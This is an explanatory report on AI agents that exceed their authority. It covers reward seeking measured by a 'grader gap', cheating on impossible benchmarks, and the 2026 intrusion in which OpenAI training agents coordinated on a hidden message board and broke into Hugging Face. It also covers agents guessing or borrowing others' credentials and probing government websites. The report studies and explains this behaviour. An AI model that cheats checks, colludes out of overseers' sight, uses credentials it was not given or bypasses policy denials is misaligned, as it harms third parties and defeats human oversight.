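A correct answer can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that wants to help the user and one that wants a high score will often give the same answer. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about a choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression. One copy learned that the grader rewards style $f$ while, say, OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy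 learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the other party's, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy uses style $f$. To take invented numbers, if the first copy uses $f$ 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points and the model is siding with the grader. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

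They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the model wasn't simply becoming more deferential to everyone. The measure also detected models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

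In one of their tests, which is close to the problem of authorisation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A model like this might respect limits only where it expects to be graded on doing so.

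These o3 checkpoints came from capabilities-focused training without safety training, so they don't show how a finished product behaves. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the released o3 scored lower than two of its training checkpoints, possibly because safety training came in between. But the researchers also saw reasoning about the reward process increase when further capabilities training followed safety training, though they had not studied this in depth. That increase would be consistent with a model losing some of its restraint.

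According to OpenAI, many of the agents in the July intrusion already had the correct answers but carried on because they believed that the scorer also checked how they had found them. The scorer made no such check, so the agents' belief about it, rather than any actual reward, can explain their persistence.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic set out to create a reward-seeking model. According to Zhang's summary in *The Troy Moment* (2026), the work shows that reward-seeking agents can break rules to pursue success in simulated cyber settings. Because the researchers created the model deliberately, the result is much stronger evidence of what a reward seeker might do than of how often ordinary training produces one.

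Even a model that attends to its grader may not care about reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For unauthorised shortcuts, the most useful distinction is whether an agent probes out of habit or as a strategy to get reward. An agent with a habit of probing would probably do it whenever it got stuck, whatever it believed about grading. A reward seeker would probably stop if it were convinced that the grader penalised probing, and might start again once it thought nobody was checking.

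### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a rival explanation in which the reward is correct, but the model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and diverges from it later. Højmark and colleagues give a standard example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which would be wrong if the coin were elsewhere.

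Agents could learn to exceed their authority in the same way. Suppose developers include the missing penalty $a$ for exceeding authority and make it large, but the permitted route works in every training task and the model never tries anything else. The penalty then never applies, so a model that has learned "finish the task" scores the same as one that has learned "finish the task with permission". They behave differently only when a login expires and the agent has to choose between guessing a password and asking.

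Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking. For this question it is better to treat the two separately, because correcting the reward would not have helped the coin-collecting agent, which needed training levels with the coin in different places.

OpenAI's review describes a likely example of generalisation and reinforcement working together. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, which is useful behaviour. In rare cases, agents without the tool began leaving messages for one another in shared infrastructure. OpenAI believes this started as generalisation from the cooperation training and that later training reinforced it. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

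This sequence suggests that lessons that were harmless in their original setting can lead a model to first try a shortcut, and that a faulty reward can then make such attempts common.

The timing of bad behaviour can help distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification. If the reward is correct but the agent has learned the wrong goal, it should behave well in training and go wrong in situations that training didn't cover. If the reward is wrong, the bad behaviour should earn high scores and become more frequent during training. OpenAI reports both effects for probing, so misspecification is the better explanation there, at least as a contributing cause. Later break-ins may have different causes.

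A stronger test would be to train two models the same way, except that one is never rewarded for an unauthorised shortcut. If both still overstepped in new situations, the faulty rewards could not be the main cause. Golechha and colleagues' control runs are a small version of this test. METR has called for something similar at full scale. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants outside researchers to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see how behaviour changes.

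Nobody outside OpenAI has published a study of what training reinforced in the research model. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The training runs had begun in May, so the evidence about what they reinforced comes from OpenAI itself.

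## Blocked tasks, long runs and the Hugging Face intrusion

An agent that has learned to look for workarounds seldom needs one while its ordinary tools work, but it becomes dangerous if it carries on after the authorised route fails. In the months before the July 2026 intrusion, agents in OpenAI's training runs met tasks they had no permitted way to finish. Some started probing the systems around them, and in July hundreds of agents did so together.

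### When the permitted options run out

Suppose an agent can think of ten ways to get a missing file, and eight of them are within its authority. It has no preference among the ten, so it picks one at random and never repeats one that failed. Its first attempt has a 20% chance of being unauthorised. If it tries four permitted options and all of them fail, the chance on the fifth attempt is 33%. After seven permitted failures the chance is 67%, and after eight it is 100%, even though the agent's attitude to rules hasn't changed.

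A real agent probably tries the permitted options first, since those are usually the obvious ones. This order delays the first violation but makes the later part of the run riskier.

An agent can always stop and report that the file is missing, so an impossible task doesn't force it to exceed its authority. For that to happen, the agent must also be persistent, meaning that it tends to carry on after failures. Developers encourage this on purpose, and OpenAI says it trained the research model behind most of the intrusion to be highly persistent. Users want persistence on a hard task, and an agent often can't tell a hard task from an impossible one until it has tried many things.

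### How risk grows with length

If each step had a 0.1% chance of a violation, as in the earlier example, and the steps were independent, 9.5% of 100-step runs and 86% of 2,000-step runs would include at least one violation.

Real steps aren't independent, and allowing for this can move the answer in either direction. Let $p_t$ be the chance of a violation at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. For a run of $n$ steps, the general formula is

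$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

Suppose a tool breaks after step 100 of a 500-step run, leaving the agent fewer permitted options and raising the chance of a violation to 1% at each remaining step. The chance of at least one violation during the run is then 98%, compared with 39% if the tool had kept working.

The risk could also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose one task in five is impossible and carries a 0.5% chance of a violation per step, while the other four carry no risk. The average is still 0.1% per step. Over 100 steps, 7.9% of runs include a violation, which is close to the 9.5% above. Over 2,000 steps the figure is only 20%, because nearly every run on an impossible task includes a violation by then and no other run does. A developer would then gain much more from finding the faulty tasks than from shortening the runs.

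### Tasks that are impossible by design

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the unit tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct function returns 2 but the altered test requires 3. They told agents to follow the description, to stop if they found a faulty test and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

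GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of realistic repair tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value in the tests. It cheated on 54% of those in which they had added a check that contradicted the original, and on 2.9% of short, single-function problems with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass.

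Letting agents submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, instead of submitting only once, raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, although the extra opportunities alone could produce a rise of this size.

The rise is also far smaller than it would be if each of ten submissions carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, in which case 98% of runs would include cheating. Most agents that didn't cheat with one submission apparently didn't cheat with ten either, which is closer to the example with the risk concentrated in a fifth of the tasks. Some of this concentration comes from differences between models, because the average includes GPT-4.1, which rarely cheated.

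In another version of the experiment, agents could flag the task for a human, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the main experiment, the instructions also mentioned stopping, but agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Some of GPT-5's cheating there therefore seems to have happened because it had no practical way to give up.

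### From a blocked spreadsheet to Hugging Face

The account of the intrusion in OpenAI's technical report begins on 8 May 2026, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After searching for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages, one of the few services available to it. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

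Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May a third agent, which did have some internet access, needed the same file. It searched public sources in several ways without success. It then tried Hugging Face, where it suspected the exercise had originated, and used a Hugging Face user's access token, which was already exposed online. As in the example of the ten options, the agent took the unauthorised step after the permitted ones had failed.

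Other agents found the notes that day and started to add their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information in the notes. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the notes as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

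In late June, agents did more serious damage during security tests. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store.

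OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet grasped that the agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data servers, obtained passwords and keys for its live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

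Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed a security incident three days later. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found evidence that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Forlini points out that this was about a week after the breach. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down work with the research model and closely related models, apart from one little-used version it found later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

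### The hardest tasks dominated the board

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, but the ratio probably exaggerates how much difficulty changed their behaviour. Agents stop once they solve their task, so stuck agents have more time to explore.

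An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models got some correct answers by a route the designers didn't intend. The second explanation is plausible because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

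OpenAI also varied how much reasoning each agent could do, and allowed some agents far more than its products do. The longer a model could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. This doesn't show that more reasoning makes a model less scrupulous, because an agent that can work longer also has more time to run out of permitted options and come across the board.

### How one request for help became an attack

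A stuck agent started the main July board. Seven hours after discovering that it could leave entries in the package store, it concluded that its task was impossible because the specified flaw could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed other agents using the same store, so it left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages.

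By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority took part. But once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Most of these agents had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% is a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond to the same invitation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

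Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They kept going because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe, mistakenly, that the scorer checked how they had found the flag. Most of their later effort went into making an illegitimate answer look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

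### What the agents knew and why they joined

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the agents understood they were exceeding their task. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used another approach. In the transcripts they checked, the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

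Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen access. A third suggested emailing a dataset's owner for permission to use the data, and asked the board for its consent. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering. Even during a break-in, these agents could apply a rule about manipulating people, so ignorance of rules is a poor explanation for what they did.

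The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
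| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the target software | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the scorer in about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or earlier attempts in about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

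Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Often the volunteer had little to lose because it already expected the scorer to reject its answer. One agent with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But agents shared so much work without any clear benefit to themselves that pursuing their own scores can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and a habit of helping peers, together with a habit of trying to get past every obstacle, would explain the behaviour better. This explanation is a guess, because the investigators didn't study the training.

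A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that had found evidence of the breach wrote, "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were an authority.

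An easy way to reach a human might have helped, as it did for the OpenAI models in ImpossibleBench. But it probably wouldn't have been enough, since these agents didn't look for a way to report even after they gained internet access.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, published before the August reports, also describes the aim as obtaining hidden answers. METR and Redwood Research disagree. They told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answers when they attacked, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer.

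The independent account seems better supported. Agents that can already produce every flag have little use for a stolen list of them, and the investigators traced the attack to projects for fooling the scorer. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, however, because OpenAI acknowledges in its companion post that many agents already had correct answers, and 89 of the 100 sampled agents expressed some interest in solutions or earlier attempts.

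The difference affects what would have prevented the attack. If the agents were trying to get the answers, storing them more securely might have been enough. If they were trying to satisfy a check that they only imagined, a stricter rule about how to obtain the flag could have been another obstacle to get around. The warning that other approaches would fail may have had this effect. The agents continued despite it, and it gave them a reason to investigate the scorer.

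Experts also disagreed about whether the agents "went rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they hadn't, because the system did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The instructions support Hobbhahn on this point. He doesn't claim that the model had malicious goals of its own, and the transcripts give little reason to think it did.

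### What the investigation could not settle

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They couldn't run the research model themselves.

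The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model was one of the two that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The findings supported by quotations and message counts are therefore more reliable than the tallies of motives.

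The transcripts also came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how many agents received an impossible task, failed and stopped without causing trouble. OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, but it doesn't give a rate. The incident therefore shows what a blocked agent can do but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

### Smaller tests with newer models

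Zhang's *The Troy Moment* tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven repair tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task had a real bug and an added test that no correct fix could pass. Zhang told the agent not to edit the tests. In some runs, Zhang also told it that another agent had edited them and either had or had not faced consequences for it. In others, a forged message claimed that the principal had given permission.

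None of the models edited a protected test in the 46 runs without extra information, or in the 104 runs that mentioned another agent's edit. With the forged permission, Fable never edited the tests, but Sol did in 2 of 7 runs when it had a full set of programming tools. Gemini did in 1 of 5 runs under a different set of instructions, then reversed the edit on its next turn.

The samples are very small, so zero violations in 46 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, or higher if runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. That is still far below GPT-5's 54%, so an impossible task is not enough by itself to make an agent break a rule.

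Sol was also one of the models in the July attack, so the conditions must matter a lot. Zhang's agents had at most 50 turns, whereas many of OpenAI's ran for days. Zhang's agents also learned from the prompt at the start that the tests were contradictory and that editing them was out of scope. They could stop, refuse or ask for a human at any turn. An agent in ExploitGym had to discover for itself that its task was impossible, and it might have spent hours searching by then.

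Zhang also ran 42 trials with teams of three agents that shared a code repository and a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the code before endorsing it or changing course. This result may not carry over to a much larger group. These boards started with no messages from other agents, whereas an agent that reached the July board during the attack found hundreds of others already at work.

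### When the system says no

In both ExploitGym and ImpossibleBench, the permitted route failed because the task was faulty. In ordinary work, somebody may also have closed a route because the agent shouldn't take it. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents treat these two situations differently. In each of its 43 scenarios, an agent's first tool call fails but a second tool could produce the same result. In some runs the agent received an error message about a technical fault, so switching tools was the right response. In others it received a message that the organisation's policy forbade the action, so the right response was to stop. The study covered nine low-cost models and 23,056 runs, with simulated tools.

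When nothing in the messages pointed to the second tool, the agents did respond differently to faults and denials. Depending on the model, they switched tools in 17–67% of runs after a fault and in 3–30% after a denial. When the message gave no reason for the failure, they behaved much as they did after a fault.

Agents showed much less of this restraint when the denial included a sentence suggesting an alternative. Developers often write such hints into error messages, for example "if this tool is unavailable, try that one". When Lian and colleagues added a hint of this kind, seven of the nine models produced the forbidden result in 46–100% of runs. The severity of the action made little difference. Across all nine models, agents bypassed 62% of denials in high-risk scenarios, which included exporting customer records and disabling security controls.

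The denials ruled out the result itself, whichever tool the agent used, so a hint in the same message didn't amount to permission. In another test, with real software, a user asked an agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside company could read, and the system replied that policy forbade placing customer data there. Without a hint, gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, stopped in all ten runs and explained why. With a hint, it put the list in the folder in nine of ten runs, each time using a tool that the hint hadn't named. It then told the user that the job was done and didn't mention the denial. The hint seems to have worked mainly by suggesting that the goal was still achievable.

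With the hint, the other two models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, got around the denial in only 17% and 3% of runs. They were also worse at recovering from real faults, even with a hint, switching to the alternative tool in 62% and 43% of runs, compared with 84–99% for the other seven. No model in the study had both a low rate of getting around denials and a high rate of recovering from faults. Making agents give up more readily would therefore prevent some violations but also a good deal of legitimate work, unless training also teaches them to consider why they were blocked.

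## Guessed, found and borrowed credentials

Login pages rarely give a reason when they reject an agent. Lian and colleagues found that agents given no reason for a failure respond much as they do to a technical fault, by looking for another way to get the same result. At a login page, that usually means trying another credential. The agent can guess a password, use a key somebody left exposed, or use one it already holds for a different purpose.

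### What the agent lacks in each case

A system's owner normally issues a credential to a particular person or program for a particular use. An agent that guesses a password has no such authorisation. Each guess is also an unauthorised act, even if it fails, because wrong guesses can lock out the real user or set off an alarm.

An outcome reward doesn't include this harm to the supplier. In the invoice example, success earned 1 and each step subtracted 0.001, so a wrong guess lowered the reward only by the steps it took. Under that reward, another one-step guess raises the agent's expected reward whenever its chance of working is above 0.1%.

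An exposed key is a credential that the system's owner issued to somebody else. A programmer who carelessly pastes her key into a public page hasn't invited strangers to use it. The system can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers, so they count against her allowance and appear in the records under her name. If the owner objects to them, she may lose her access.

A borrowed credential is harder to recognise as a problem because the agent holds it legitimately. Suppose a company gives an agent a key to its payment system to look up old invoices, and the key also allows payments. A manager later asks the agent to deal with a supplier's complaint about a late bill, and the agent uses the key to pay the bill, although the company issued the key only for reading records.

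Using a guessed, found or borrowed credential can look like ordinary problem-solving to an agent. A request fails, the agent supplies a different string of text, and the request succeeds, as in much legitimate programming. An agent that has to get a project running will often search its configuration files for a key and use it without asking, and this is usually what the user wants. Whether it is acceptable depends on whose key it is and what it is for, and the file may not contain either fact. In some security exercises, guessing a weak password is the intended solution, so a model that trains on them can be rewarded for something that would be a violation elsewhere.

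But ignorance can't explain every case. The agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about a leaked token used the token anyway.

### Gemini and the three companies

Google's Gemini both guessed and found credentials during testing in May 2026. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, was running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a designated system and retrieve hidden information. The target was a fictional company's software. According to Sabin, the company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini had internet access that Irregular hadn't intended to give it.

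Google learned of the break-ins only in July. Irregular says it notified all the affected AI companies late that month. The Wall Street Journal made the story public on 18 September, and Google confirmed it. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) describes the break-ins as the first known case of Google's AI systems doing this autonomously. Google says it made sure the three organisations knew, but it hasn't named them.

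Google had decided that the incident didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google decided this because it considered the incident a case of "mistaken identity", not misalignment. Heather Adkins, the Google vice president quoted earlier, also said that "the model acted appropriately".

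Her main evidence is that the model stopped "in all three of these instances", as she told the news agency AFP. Google says it stopped because it had realised the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered. Stopping does set Gemini apart from OpenAI's agents in the July intrusion, which knew that Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on. If Gemini had learned only to get the flag, it would have had little reason to stop.

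But the model stopped only after it had got in. A careful human tester who found a login page on the open internet would check who owned it before trying any passwords. "Acted appropriately" therefore describes the end of each episode better than the beginning. Adkins also said that the events show the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly, which suggests that the model did do something wrong.

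Google's statement is also imprecise about what the model did. Adkins said that it "guessed credentials" to access the websites, but according to the Journal, it guessed at only one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. This affects how easily the model could have noticed its mistake, because a repository often contains clues about whose credentials it holds, while a bare login page may not. A transcript would show more clearly than a company's summary when the model noticed and what prompted it to.

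### Keys that belonged to someone else

Agents that had permission to use the internet have also taken other people's API keys, which are codes that let a program use an online service. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers searched for traces of agents that OpenAI seemingly built. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had searched the open web for exposed keys and used them to collect data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. One key came from an obscure code-sharing page.

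The researchers acknowledged that although the agents got round restrictions on automated access, the statistics were public and no private FBI database was involved. Almost anyone could also have obtained a key by asking for one. That makes the harm small, but it also makes the shortcut harder to excuse, since an authorised route was available.

Some of the harm fell on the people whose keys the agents used. DeGraff linked the same activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests recorded the agents' crime-data queries in a log that anyone could read. The queries included one user's key, which could already be found in another obscure place.

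Anthropic reported a similar case before any of these, in its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. A user asked the model to tag a pull request, a proposed code change, on GitHub. The model wasn't logged in, and it searched for a credential instead of asking the user to log in. It found a misplaced access token and used it, though it knew the token belonged to a different user.

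The task was trivial, and the person who had just asked for help could have solved the problem. A long run, an impossible task or a competitive test can't explain this case. As in the other cases, asking would have ended the attempt without a result, while using the token produced one. The system card treats such behaviour as a tendency to act without first seeking permission, but it reports individual examples, which can't show how often the model did this.

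### Ordinary questions about public statistics

Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, agents made about 16,500 attempts, or roughly 240 a day, to get data from a statistics site run by the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Rowan H-J (2026) reconstructed their activity from public records in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*.

The agents in this case were guessing the names of data fields, although some headlines suggest they were guessing passwords. The site's API, the interface through which programs request data, returns data only if a request uses the right names, so the agents tried names until some worked. The data they obtained was already public and included scores for Norway, Iceland and Denmark on an index of productive capacity.

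The agents nevertheless got around two limits. One was a restriction on the kind of request that the UN's interface would accept. The other was in their own tools, which seem to have allowed them only to read web pages. Rowan H-J suggests that OpenAI may have set this limit to stop agents from changing things online. Agents also disguised some requests to avoid a filter that didn't exist, much as the agents in July worked to satisfy a check that nobody had built.

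They also used a key that the UN's web page sends to every visitor's browser when it displays a chart. The key is therefore no secret, and using it is a very mild form of borrowing. But the site's operators supplied it so that the page could fetch data for a reader, not so that automated systems could test the interface thousands of times.

Rowan H-J considers it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's. Of 54 internet addresses behind related activity on a public wiki, 45 had also been used for wiki edits that OpenAI has confirmed its agents made. Some of the agents' pages had labels containing "CHATGPT" or "OAI". OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN. It said most of the activity it had examined so far involved routine research, such as reading public pages to answer questions. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, considered the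 behaviour close to hacking but thought it was very aggressive data collection.

The exact questions the agents were trying to answer are unknown, but Rowan H-J thinks they came from a set that OpenAI uses to train or evaluate its models. If the agents were in training, a check on the answer alone would have rewarded the workarounds, because they produced data.

### Attempts and successful entries

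The UN case came from a larger set of records that Transluce, an AI research lab, had published three days earlier. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 requests, dating from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents. The evidence is stronger from 6 March 2026, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and then tried a more elaborate workaround.

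In three cases, agents went further and tested a website's software for security flaws. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. These attacks involved no credentials. The researchers describe only a few probes and "no evidence of exploitation", according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). It also quotes the New York Times as saying that OpenAI confirmed all three cases.

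A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, described two more rudimentary and unsuccessful attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and the other against Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed the sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' stated policies. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information.

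Transluce was also more cautious about who was responsible. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026) quotes Transluce as calling the tactics "consistent with" earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI. Similar tactics at a similar time make a shared origin likely, but they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's confirmation.

Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had succeeded in gaining unauthorised access to non-public government information, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce, whose researchers worked from what agents had sent through a public service. A website's owner can examine its own systems and find unauthorised access that left no trace elsewhere. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister,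 complained that OpenAI had taken three months to tell his government.

| Target | What agents did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies (Gemini) | Guessed a password at one, used found credentials at two | Entered all three, reportedly took nothing |
| FBI crime statistics | Used other people's exposed keys | Obtained public data |
| UN trade statistics | Guessed field names and got round limits on requests | Obtained public data |
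| University of New Mexico, Data USA, Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tested the software for flaws | No evidence in Transluce's records that the attacks worked |
| US Department of Education, Library and Archives Canada | Made basic hacking attempts | Failed |
| Australian government information | Gained unauthorised access | Reached non-public information |

The harm from an attempt depends mostly on whether it succeeds, but success has no bearing on whether the agent had permission to try. A failed attack on a government website comes from the same tendency as a successful one, and it may have failed only because the site was well defended.

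The agents in Transluce's records had ordinary research tasks, so agents can try to hack without being told to. This weakens one plausible explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion, that OpenAI's agents attacked a company because they were already attacking things in a security test. A trained habit of looking for a way round every obstacle would explain both the intrusion and these cases, but the records contain the agents' requests and not their reasoning. The records also can't show how many agents met the same obstacles and gave up.

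### The confused deputy

Cable and colleagues' records exist because the agents sent their requests through urlquery.net, a free service for checking suspicious links. A person submits a web address, and the service opens the page in an isolated browser and displays what it finds. It has full internet access so that it can do this. Agents with restricted access had the service open pages for them, and so used permission they didn't have themselves.

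Computer scientists call a program in the service's position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a system folder because it kept statistics there about its own use. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the billing records.

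Every check in this story worked, but the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it couldn't specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that includes permission to use it, so users can give the compiler only files they are allowed to change. A user who can't write to the billing file therefore can't pass it to the compiler.

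An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its harness may hold logins for email, payments and a code repository, and any of them will work for whatever request the agent is carrying out. The Opus 4.6 system card gives an example in which the model had access to Slack, a workplace chat program, through a particular tool. When it needed information that its tools didn't provide, it found the Slack token on the machine and used it directly to message a question-answering bot in a public channel from its user's account. The token was valid and belonged to the user, but it was there for the tool to use.

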